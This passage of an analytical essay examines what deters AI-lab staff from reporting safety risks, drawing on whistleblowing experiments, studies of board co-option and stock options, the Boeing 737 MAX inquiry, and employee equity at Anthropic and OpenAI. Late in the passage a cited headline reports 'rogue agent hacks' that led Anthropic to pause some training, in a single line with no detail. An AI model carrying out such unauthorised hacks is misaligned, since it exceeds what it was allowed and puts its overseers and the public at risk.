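The manager could then "break the law", which doubled a fund shared by the firm but took $1 from each member of the public. Each employee had to say whether they would report the manager if this happened. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and did not compensate the public. In some sessions the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether the public knew about their losses, and whether they could send a smiling or frowning face to employees who reported. The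 table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| | No reward, no faces | Reward only | Faces only | Reward and faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public unaware of its losses | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Rewards made employees much more willing to report in three of the four comparisons. The prospect of being judged reduced reporting by about 16 percentage points on average when the public was unaware of its losses, and raised reporting by about the same amount when the public was aware, but the increase occurred only because of the sessions with rewards. Each cell of the table had only about 25 employees, so the individual percentages are rough.

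Butler and colleagues suggest that employees expected disapproval when the public did not understand the harm. If so, the employees were too pessimistic. Across all the sessions in which members of the public could send whistleblowers a smile or a frown, 63% sent a smile and 4% a frown, and smiles were more common when the public was unaware of its losses. Someone at an AI lab who wants to report an obscure technical risk may similarly underestimate the public's sympathy. The experiment did not test what colleagues would think, because the researchers deliberately left out messages from inside the firm.

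The experiment did provide a little evidence about owing money to colleagues. Employees who owed more of their earlier winnings to their teammates were less willing to report the manager. Those whose team had answered twice as many questions as they had answered alone were about 17 percentage points less likely to report than those whose teammates had added nothing. However, the researchers did not assign this debt at random, and people who were worse at the puzzles may have differed in other ways.

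Only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law, and an employee's decision to report took effect in just three firms. Almost all the evidence therefore consists of commitments that employees made before they knew what their manager had done. These commitments are more informative than survey answers because employees knew they could lose money as a result, but employees never had to report a manager they had just caught.

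### When other people refuse first

Employees in an AI lab can often see what their colleagues do before deciding for themselves. In a 1965 variation on his obedience experiments, the psychologist Stanley Milgram examined how much this matters. An experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake and the man was working with Milgram. In this version, two more of Milgram's assistants posed as fellow participants. One refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210.

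When companions stopped first, 36 of Milgram's 40 real participants defied the experimenter before reaching the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 14 of 40 who faced him without companions. Many of Milgram's participants already had doubts. In *Dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) describe his research as a study of what makes most adults comply even while they disagree aloud. Seeing someone else stop may have helped people act on an objection they already held, much as each new signature on a letter can bring in people who were waiting for others to sign.

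Because two people refused, the experiment does not show how much effect a single dissenter would have had. Some participants also suspected that the shocks were fake, which would have made it easier to carry on. Refusing to take part is also different from reporting someone. An engineer who declines to work on a rushed launch may make it easier for teammates to decline too, but the board will not learn of the problem unless somebody reports it.

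### From students to AI researchers

These experiments are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. The reward in Butler and colleagues' game changed an employee's earnings by $5, in a session that paid about $29 on average. A researcher at an AI lab may have unvested shares worth many years' salary, and nobody knows whether the effect grows in proportion to the sum. In other respects, the experiments were harsher than working at an AI lab. Players whom every group rejected in Reuben and Stephenson's game earned nothing until the next vote, while a sought-after researcher could soon find another job.

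In Packer's theory, deep attachment to a group can lead people to challenge it. A painting quiz is also unlikely to create such attachment, so these experiments barely test the theory.

Punishment was also automatic in both games, so once someone reported a liar or a law-breaking manager, the chance of success in the cost-of-speaking formula was close to 100%. Employees who use a company's internal channel have no such guarantee. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which misconduct was punished mildly and hesitantly, as fraud surveys suggest it often is in companies. Almost nobody reported, and misconduct was more common than when there was no reporting system. A lab that opens a safety hotline but rarely acts on the calls could therefore end up worse off than before.

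The main difficulty in applying these experiments to AI labs is that participants knew what counted as wrongdoing. Reuben and Stephenson's players saw the true figure beside the false one, and Butler and colleagues told everyone that the manager had broken the law. In an AI lab, two competent researchers may disagree about whether the same test results show that a model is dangerous, and the one who wants to release it may be neither dishonest nor disloyal.

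Encouraging more reports has a drawback, because some of them will be mistaken. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) found in a laboratory experiment that legal protection for whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour, but that unfounded claims gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. Suppose a lab's staff file 10 reports a year, 8 of them sound, and new protections raise this to 40 reports, 16 of them sound. Sound reports would double, but each investigation would be half as likely to find a real problem. A safety committee with little time might respond by opening fewer investigations.

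Uncertainty can also stop people before they even consider reporting. The students in Bocchiaro's experiment knew that the study had harmed people, and they still rarely reported the request to hide it. A researcher with one ambiguous test result, whose most respected colleague thinks it is noise, may never conclude that there is anything to report.

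## Company records, staff surveys and accident inquiries outside AI

The records of large companies show who joined a board and when, who received stock options and who lost a job. Personal and financial ties do not arise at random, so researchers who use these records spend much of their effort separating the effects of a tie from the effects of whatever produced it.

### Directors who owe the chief executive their seats

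*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors who had joined the board after the chief executive took office, using companies in the S&P 1500, a US stock index, from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 47% of directors were co-opted in this sense, even though 69% of directors met the usual definition of independence, which excludes employees and people with other ties to the company. The co-opted share kept rising over a chief executive's tenure, while the independent share hardly changed. A board could therefore look as independent as before even though the chief executive had had a say in choosing many more of its members.

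The researchers found that when the co-opted share of a board rose by 32 percentage points, or about three seats on a board of ten, the link between poor stock returns and the chief executive's dismissal weakened by almost two-thirds. The chief executive's pay also rose by about 7%, without becoming clearly more dependent on the share price. Directors' legal independence explained little of either result, but boards monitored more strictly when they had more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive. Those directors had hired the chief executive, so directors seem freer to monitor someone they chose than someone to whom they owe their seats.

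Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as a dismissal. This measure includes a 55-year-old who left for a better job but misses a 62-year-old whom the board fired. Their result concerns how closely departures followed returns, not how often they happened. In the same calculations, early departures were more common when more of the board was co-opted, perhaps partly because the co-opted share is highest late in a chief executive's tenure. The result therefore doesn't mean that co-opted boards never dismiss chief executives, only that they seem to do so with less regard to performance.

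A successful chief executive stays longer and so appoints more directors, which could produce some of these patterns without any loyalty. The researchers therefore compared each company with itself over time and allowed for the chief executive's tenure. They also used a 2002 rule change, when the main American stock exchanges began to require boards with a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new ones, who were co-opted by definition because the chief executive was already in office. This raised the co-opted share for reasons that had little to do with the company's performance.

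The pay result held up well in this test. The weaker link between returns and dismissals appeared again, but was only just distinguishable from chance. The test did not clearly confirm the finding that chief executives with co-opted boards invest more. An AI lab that responded to a scandal by appointing new independent directors would raise its co-opted share in the same way.

Weak discipline of managers may have benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted independent directors to more innovation, on the theory that managers take on riskier research when they are less likely to lose their jobs over a failure. This is an advantage for a research company, but the same protection covers a manager who puts the public at risk by releasing a product too early.

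Co-opted boards may also weaken outside pressure on managers. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, found that such boards adopt more takeover defences, which help protect managers from being replaced by a new owner. The effect was smaller at companies with better governance in other respects and more women on the board and in management.

### Old friends and people the chief executive appointed

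Being friends with the chief executive is different from owing them a board seat, and a director can have either tie without the other. In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) studied ties that directors and chief executives had formed outside the company. They counted a tie if both currently served at another company, had once worked for the same employer, had attended the same school at the same time, or were active in the same club or charity. Their data covered 2,083 companies and 20,189 directors from 2000 to 2007. In a typical year, about 16% of directors had at least one such tie, and most of those directors still counted as legally independent. At the bank Citi, 56% of directors had such a tie in 2001.

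Boards often change because a company is in trouble, so comparing companies before and after any change would be misleading. Fracassi and Tate therefore concentrated on 101 independent directors who died and 866 who had reached the company's mandatory retirement age. Of these 967 directors, 151 had a tie to the chief executive. When a connected director left, the ratio of the company's market value to the book value of its assets rose about 7% more than when an unconnected director left.

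That estimate is fairly rough. In the main comparison it was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if ties made no difference, a gap this large would still arise by chance up to one time in ten. Only 17 of the connected directors died, while the other 134 retired at a predictable age, so their companies had time to prepare. However, a separate comparison with similar companies that had lost no director gave almost the same figure. The gain appeared mainly where shareholders had weak rights, which suggests that other checks can partly make up for a friendly board, but the difference between companies with strong and weak rights could be due to chance.

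Companies with more connected boards also bought other companies more often. Their bids cost their own shareholders an average of $473 million, $354 million more than other companies' bids did. The chief executive usually initiates a big acquisition, but the board has to approve it, so these directors approved bids they could have refused.

Khanna, Kim and Lu (2013), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, found that fraud was more likely, and detection less likely, where the chief executive had appointed more of the senior executives and directors. Such chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs once the fraud came out. Ties through past employment, education or social organisations had no significant effect.

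It is hard to estimate how often fraud happens because the records contain only the frauds that somebody caught. If 2% of companies are caught in a given year, perhaps 10% committed fraud and a fifth of those were caught, or perhaps 4% committed fraud and half were caught. The separate estimates of how often companies commit fraud and how often they are caught therefore depend on a statistical model as well as on the records.

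These two studies of personal ties are compatible. A director may approve a friend's expensive takeover but refuse to hide a crime that could send both of them to prison. Fraud is also rare, so a study could miss a modest effect of friendship. Fracassi and Tate also found that powerful chief executives were more likely to bring in directors they already knew, so some of the apparent effect of friendship may come from the chief executive having chosen the director.

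For an AI lab, a risky acquisition is a better comparison than a concealed fraud. Releasing a model too early is often legal, the chief executive wants to do it, and a director can sincerely believe it is a good idea. Friendship could sway that decision even if it would never lead anyone to conceal a fraud. The same ties may bring directors useful information, as the friendly-board theory predicts. *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (2022) cites research in which ties to executives improved a board's advice but impaired its monitoring.

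The finding about executives may matter as much to labs as the finding about directors. A head of safety promoted by the chief executive can be in the same position as a co-opted director, and sees far more of what happens inside the company.

### Stock options and silence

Executives who falsify accounts need other people to keep quiet, including staff with no say in who sits on the board. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies buy that silence with stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. They studied 784 cases at 663 American companies that faced shareholder class actions between 1996 and 2011, according to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*. Companies granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting and cut their grants by 32% afterwards,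 Fortune (2017) reported. Misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

Stock options give an employee a stronger reason to stay silent than shares of the same value do, because a fall in the share price reduces the value of options by a larger percentage. Suppose an employee can buy shares at $20 when the market price is $30, so each option would bring a profit of $10. If a colleague's report then lowers the price to $21, a shareholder loses 30%, but the option would bring only $1 if used at once, a loss of 90%. An employee who can wait for a recovery loses somewhat less.

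This is probably the most important finding from other companies for AI labs whose staff hold much of their wealth in equity, because a public warning can cost colleagues money as well as the person who gives it. Call and colleagues read the larger grants as consistent with managers trying to discourage whistleblowing, but options granted only to attract talent give staff the same reason to stay quiet.

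Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence for that reading "largely circumstantial" and asked for more research to rule out alternatives. One is that a company short of cash may misstate its accounts and also, because it cannot afford higher salaries, pay staff in options. Another is that a company that has inflated its share price may find options an unusually cheap way to pay. In either case, option grants would rise during misreporting even if nobody had thought about whistleblowers.

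Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, studied 9,508 annual records from ordinary companies, not only those accused of fraud, between 2004 and 2016. They looked for earnings management, which means bending accounts or business decisions to give a misleading picture of performance. Companies whose staff held more stock options did more of it, and tended to use business decisions, such as overproducing goods to lower the apparent cost of each item, rather than accounting adjustments. Neither cash shortages nor overvalued shares explained the pattern, though cash shortages did seem to affect how many options companies granted.

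Holderness and colleagues could not tell whether employees or executives were behind the misleading figures. Their results therefore better support a general link between options and misreporting than the claim that options keep witnesses quiet. The pattern was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person's work has more effect on the share price and colleagues can watch one another more easily. It was weaker where boards had more independent directors. This is in some tension with *Co-opted Boards*, which found that legal independence explained little about how boards treated the chief executive. Perhaps directors who would not dismiss a chief executive still read the accounts carefully.

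Better data on individual pay show a similar pattern. *Rank-and-file accounting employee compensation and financial reporting quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2024) used data on what companies paid their own accountants. According to the summary in Murray's *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?* (2023), the data covered 384 listed companies from 2000 to 2004. Companies that paid their accountants more in total produced better financial reports, while those that tied more of the pay to profits or the share price produced worse ones. The contrast was greater where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting.

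These are correlations, and they may arise because companies that care about honest accounts also pay their accountants well. But they suggest considering how much a lab pays the people who test its models separately from the form of that pay. A large salary gives a safety evaluator something to lose by being fired, but it does not fall in value when the evaluator delays a release. Who sets the pay also matters. Armstrong warned that executives who set their accountants' pay have an opportunity to encourage complicity, and argued that boards should oversee that pay.

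Shares can also give people a reason to report, since shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud early, as *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out. That reasoning is most convincing for people who must keep their shares for years. Someone who can sell next month may gain by keeping a problem quiet until then.

### Who exposes fraud, and at what cost

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator responsible for policing such fraud. Access to inside information and financial incentives both made an important difference to who exposed fraud.

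Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. Health care is a useful comparison because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, since a nurse or clerk can sometimes recognise a false bill more easily than a bank employee can recognise a false valuation. But the gap is consistent with the laboratory game in which a $5 reward made people much more willing to report. When an AI researcher warns about a dangerous model, however, there is usually no recovered money to share, even if the warning prevents enormous harm.

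Of the employees who spoke up and whom Dyck and colleagues could identify, 82% said that their employer had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their duties. The risk to a typical employee who reports a problem is probably lower, because people who lose their jobs have more reason to go public, and warnings that managers heed rarely become fraud cases. But employees who are deciding whether to report a problem mostly hear about the cases that became public.

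In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used increases in American states' unemployment benefits to test whether fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet. Higher benefits make losing a job less painful but give employees no new information about the workplace. Employees filed more workplace safety complaints after benefits rose, which suggests that some had already known of hazards and kept silent for fear of losing their jobs. However, a state may change its benefits when its economy is changing in other ways, so this is not quite a random experiment.

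Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's study is useful here because it concerns physical danger rather than false accounts, and because it examines unemployment benefits, which reduce the damage from dismissal in the formula for speaking up without appealing to anyone's conscience. The amounts are much smaller than those at AI labs. Unemployment benefits may pay a factory worker's rent, but they would do little for a researcher who stands to lose $3 million in unvested shares. For that researcher, a rule that let dismissed whistleblowers keep their shares would be a closer equivalent.

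### The cases that nobody found

Studies of exposed frauds can mislead in either direction about the effect of stock options. The table gives two scenarios for 100 hypothetical frauds at companies that grant many options, and compares both with one set of 100 hypothetical frauds at companies that grant few.

| | Frauds | Exposed by anyone | Exposed by employees | Employees' share of exposed frauds |
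|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Few options | 100 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Many options, which silence staff | 100 | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Many options, which have no effect on staff | 100 | 80 | 20 | 25% |

In one hypothetical case, stock options silence staff, and employees expose a quarter as many frauds as they otherwise would. A researcher who sees only exposed frauds would find the employees' share merely halved, because the data omit the worst companies, where staff stayed silent and the fraud was never exposed. In a second case, staff report equally often whether their company grants many options or few. But companies that grant many happen to attract more attention from investors, who uncover more frauds. The employees' share therefore falls, which makes it look as though options deterred them.

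This is a serious problem for the finding by Call and colleagues, because all the misreporting companies they studied had been sued. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in later work that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If so, most of the evidence about what keeps a fraud hidden is in companies that no researcher can identify.

Evidence from listed companies is also hard to apply to founder-led private ones. Directors of a listed company see its share price every day, and a poor price gives them a reason outsiders will accept for dismissing the chief executive. A private lab has no daily price, and where founders control the votes, nobody can buy the company and replace them. If friendly boards do the most damage where shareholders are weak, personal ties could matter more at such a lab than they did in the S&P 1500. However, company records barely capture the bargaining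 power of staff who are as hard to replace as AI researchers.

Co-option is also harder to measure at a founder-led company. If the founder is still chief executive, almost every other director joined later, so the measure barely distinguishes between them. *Co-opted Boards* found that the strictest monitors were independent directors who were on the board before the chief executive took office, and a founder-led company may have none.

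### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Most of these studies, like the laboratory games, concern wrongdoing that people can recognise. Boeing's engineers on the 737 MAX airliner faced a problem closer to an AI researcher's, because they had to judge how a system would behave in conditions that nobody had fully tested. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

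The Democratic majority on the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. Much of it concerns an arrangement in which Boeing employees certified parts of the aircraft on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA delegates this work because it has too few specialists to check everything itself and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. The employees, whom Boeing called authorised representatives, were supposed to put the FAA's interests first in this work, but Boeing selected them, paid them and managed their careers. Under an older system, the FAA had appointed such people directly.

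In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the first version of the MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, even though the representatives were not junior staff and had both a legal role and a reporting channel. The survey measured perceptions, so it does not show how many decisions changed.

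The committee also reported that one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about the effect of faulty sensor data on MCAS and about the software activating repeatedly, both of which turned out to be central to the crashes. His colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not take them to the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative agreed to this.

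The first representative objected despite his dependence on Boeing, but that dependence may have affected where he took the objection. He spoke to colleagues who worked for the same company and to the same schedule, and never told the regulator, which could have withheld approval. He may have been afraid, accepted his colleagues' technical assurances, or thought that he had done his duty by raising the matter internally. An engineer at an AI lab who tells teammates about a worrying test result, and then accepts their explanation, could leave the board as uninformed as the regulator was.

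Boeing also had a great deal of money at stake. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. According to the committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA about a simulator session in which one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and considered the result catastrophic. The official assumption was that pilots would react within four seconds. It is impossible to tell from the evidence how much this commercial pressure influenced individual engineers, as opposed to loyalty to colleagues or fear for their jobs.

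Experts who did not work for Boeing could still be overruled in its favor. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts, including a dispute over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from debris if an engine broke apart. An outside evaluator at an AI lab could be overruled in the same way if the findings go to someone who is anxious to keep the lab's cooperation.

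In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and a rushed schedule were creating safety risks. He recommended shutting down the production line until the factory had caught up. He later testified that he told the programme head the military would stop for problems like these, and that the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Production continued, and Pierson retired that August. After the first crash, he wrote to the chief executive and then to the board.

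Pierson had rank, expertise and access to the person in charge, but no authority to stop production. His warning was about manufacturing, while investigators mainly blamed the crashes on the design of MCAS and on failures in training and maintenance. Boeing denied that factory conditions contributed to the crashes. A shutdown might have been justified by what Pierson knew, but it might not have prevented either crash.

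The inquiry has the same bias as the fraud records, because it began with a disaster. Its investigators knew which of thousands of engineering doubts had mattered, and had little reason to look for cases where a representative had won an argument. Republicans on the committee objected to relying on what they called a partisan investigation. But many of the findings rest on Boeing's own emails, minutes and survey, which staff wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

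In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA the power to approve who serves as an authorised representative, protected representatives' direct contact with FAA staff, and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with their work, but Boeing continued to pay the representatives' salaries.

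## Shares, vesting and what staff stand to lose

Boeing's representatives depended on the company for their salaries. Many people at AI labs also hold shares, which by late 2026 could be worth far more than their salaries.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market, and trading began on 19 November. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Fore (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that the company's 5,300 employees held equity worth about $232 billion at that price, or $44 million each on average.

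That total combines stock options with restricted stock units, which are promises of free shares once an employee meets certain conditions, usually a period of service. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. When trading began, employees had not met the service condition for any of those units. The units were worth about $85 billion at the offer price, or $16 million per employee, and anyone who left before meeting the condition would lose them. Some of the options may not have vested either.

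Many employees hold much less than the average. The prospectus gives only totals, but Fore relays an estimate that at least 400 early hires each had stakes worth $100 million or more at the offer price, which leaves less for everyone else. The total excludes shares that employees already own.

If bad news lowers Anthropic's share price, the typical employee option loses only a slightly larger percentage of its value than a share does, because its purchase price, $2.91 on average, is far below the offer price. A 10% fall from the offer price would reduce the profit on the option by 10.4%. Newer options probably have higher purchase prices and would lose a larger percentage of their value.

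Anthropic's lock-up, an agreement that restricts insiders' sales for a time after a listing, limited staff other than the founders to selling up to 10% of their stock on the first day. Another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes further possible release dates, the last being 76 days after the prospectus.

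The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). That fall reduced the value of the average award, about 528,000 shares, by $7.6 million. Before the listing, nobody could see the company's price change from hour to hour. An employee considering a public warning can now work out that a 5% fall from the offer price would cost the average colleague about $2.2 million.

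### OpenAI's share sales

OpenAI's staff still depend on tender offers to sell their shares. In October 2025 outside investors bought about $6.6 billion of vested shares from more than 600 current and former employees, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, or about $2.25 billion in total, so the other sellers averaged roughly $8 million. In 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

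Former employees could sell shares in both rounds, which makes leaving less costly than it would be if only current staff could take part. But OpenAI still decides when to hold the next sale and who may join it.

A public listing would end most of that dependence. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Sam Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

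Selling some shares doesn't necessarily reduce an employee's stake in the company's success. Anthropic held a tender offer in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, and its listing in November valued it at more than four times as much. If the share price rose in proportion, an employee who sold half their shares in April would have had a remaining half worth more in November than twice the value of all their shares before the sale. They would have had cash to live on if they resigned, but also more money that depended on the share price.

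### What leaders and witnesses own

Anthropic's filing gives the clearest account of what any lab's leaders own. Each of its seven co-founders holds 231 million to 244 million shares, worth $19 billion to $20 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company also granted Dario and Daniela Amodei about 2.9 million restricted stock units each during 2026. These vest quarterly over several years, but only while the Amodeis remain at the company.

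At the offer price, the Amodei siblings' units were worth about $244 million each. A fall of just over 1% in the share price would cost either of them as much as losing all of those units. They therefore have little financial reason to stay until the units vest, but a strong one to care about the company's commercial success.

Anthropic says it pays its co-founders equally. This also gives them similar financial interests in a profitable release. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would still have about $4 billion at the offer price, and a higher share price would make the gift larger.

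*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Daniela Amodei's disclosed stake includes about 264,500 options and restricted stock units held by her husband, Holden Karnofsky. They were worth up to $22 million at the offer price. That is small compared with her own fortune but large for Karnofsky, who joined the company to work on rules that could delay a model.

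The Amodeis' units reward them for staying, but Elon Musk's awards at SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI, reward him for raising SpaceX's market value. Gerut describes two awards, totalling 1.3 billion restricted shares, that depend on SpaceX reaching certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space.

OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, but witnesses in Musk's lawsuit gave some figures under oath. Ilya Sutskever estimated his stake at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported, which is roughly 0.8% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. He also testified that he had turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI, so he had not always chosen based on money. When he explained his part in Altman's removal in 2023, he said he cared about OpenAI and did not want it to be destroyed. Its destruction would also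 have wiped out his stake, so we can't tell from his testimony whether he wanted to protect the company, his stake or both.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, confirmed under cross-examination by Musk's lawyers that his stake was worth more than $10 million, The American Bazaar reported. The stake gave him a financial reason to favour OpenAI against Musk. But he testified that he had called Musk's approach to building advanced AI "reckless" at a staff meeting in 2018, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers displayed a joke trophy that colleagues, including Dario Amodei, had later given him for the remark. If his account is right, he criticised Musk before he had that financial reason.

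Leaders may also own part of a competitor, in which case they could gain from the success of both companies. When OpenAI arranged a share sale in 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark seemed eligible to sell any OpenAI shares they had kept. Eligibility does not show that they owned shares, and Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees were taking part.

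### Leaving two months early

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026. The first would have vested around November, the month the company began trading. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Axios did not report the size of his grant.

The table shows how a vesting date affects such a decision, using a hypothetical grant of $8 million in shares that vest monthly over four years at a constant price. One lab makes new staff wait six months for the first instalment, and the other has no waiting period.

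| Time of leaving | Kept, with a six-month wait | Gained by staying two more months | Kept, with no wait | Gained by staying two more months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| After 4 months | $0 | $1,000,000 | $667,000 | $333,000 |
| After 6 months | $1,000,000 | $333,000 | $1,000,000 | $333,000 |

If a lab has a six-month vesting cliff, meaning new staff wait six months for their first shares, someone who leaves after four months gives up six months' worth of shares by not staying another two months. That is three times as much as they would give up at a lab without a cliff. The difference disappears once the first shares vest. OpenAI's decision to drop its cliff should therefore make it easier to leave early, although it also gives new recruits an interest in the share price sooner.

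Coxon's warning was more credible because he had visibly given something up and could not profit from Anthropic's shares. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. But Coxon still had a financial interest in the industry, because he owned shares in OpenAI. A warning that hurt only Anthropic might have raised the value of those shares, while one that led governments to slow the whole industry would probably have lowered it.

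### Which money should bind most

Dollar for dollar, unvested shares should discourage an employee from reporting a problem more than vested shares or cash would, because an employee who is dismissed loses them. Suppose three employees each have $10 million, one in unvested shares, one in vested shares that can't be sold yet, and one in cash from an earlier sale. Dismissal would cost the first the whole $10 million. Under ordinary terms the other two would keep theirs, though OpenAI's exit agreements once threatened even vested shares.

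If a delayed release reduced the share price by 20%, the employee with unvested shares and the employee with vested shares would each lose $2 million on paper, while the one with cash would lose nothing. An employee who reports confidentially to a safety committee may risk only their unvested shares. A public warning, or a vote to hold back a profitable model, can also reduce the value of shares that vested years ago.

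Staff who cannot sell their vested shares may also struggle to pay a lawyer or live without a salary, even if they are rich on paper. Cash should make it easier to object, as in the earlier example of the researcher who had already sold $30 million of shares. The 75 people who reached the limit in OpenAI's 2025 sale had that freedom, even if they still owned other shares.

### Researchers who are hard to replace

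The most sought-after researchers may be able to object even when they hold a lot of unvested equity, because their employer would also lose a lot if they left. A competitor that wants them badly enough can offer to replace the shares they would forfeit. Curi reports that top researchers have won favourable vesting schedules and enormous pay, and that their employers largely let them criticise the industry in public. An OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

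OpenAI's employees claim some credit for the company's shift towards regulation, which included backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

Employees have reason to exaggerate their influence, but some of their critics describe it too. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. Other sources told Curi that executives were instead adapting to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and had come to see some regulation as inevitable. Both explanations could be true, since a chief executive may give way to staff more readily when politicians are asking for the same thing.

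Staff also called for restraint despite the prospect of a listing. In the summer of 2026, while both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it too, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Signing a letter that the chief executive supports takes less courage than opposing a release he wants, so the letter is weak evidence that wealthy staff will stand up to their leaders.

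Curi describes the influential researchers as a small group. A recent recruit with ordinary skills may have most of their wealth in unvested shares and no competitor offering to compensate them for losing those shares. If that recruit notices a dangerous test result, a famous colleague's bargaining power helps only if the colleague takes up the concern.

No public data link individual employees' holdings to whether they objected. Anthropic's prospectus does not break its totals down by employee, and the stakes disclosed in court belong to a few prominent people. The end of the lock-up, when Anthropic staff can sell their shares, offers a partial test. If unsellable shares keep people quiet, we would expect more staff to speak out or resign after that date. But a rise in objections might have another cause, such as a new model that frightened staff.

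## Who appoints whom: boards, founders and personal relationships

Staff can threaten to leave a lab, but only the people above its chief executive can dismiss that executive, and someone has to choose those people. The table shows the formal powers at four labs. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and xAI belongs to SpaceX.

| Lab | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the lab's chief | Who can block a release if its chief objects | Who chose them |
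|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Company board | Safety and Security Committee | Foundation directors, who also choose new Foundation directors |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders largely control the other seats | Company board | Company board | Trustees, who also choose new trustees; the founders |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with its two founders holding most votes | Alphabet's chief executive | Alphabet's chief executive or board | Alphabet's board; its shareholders |
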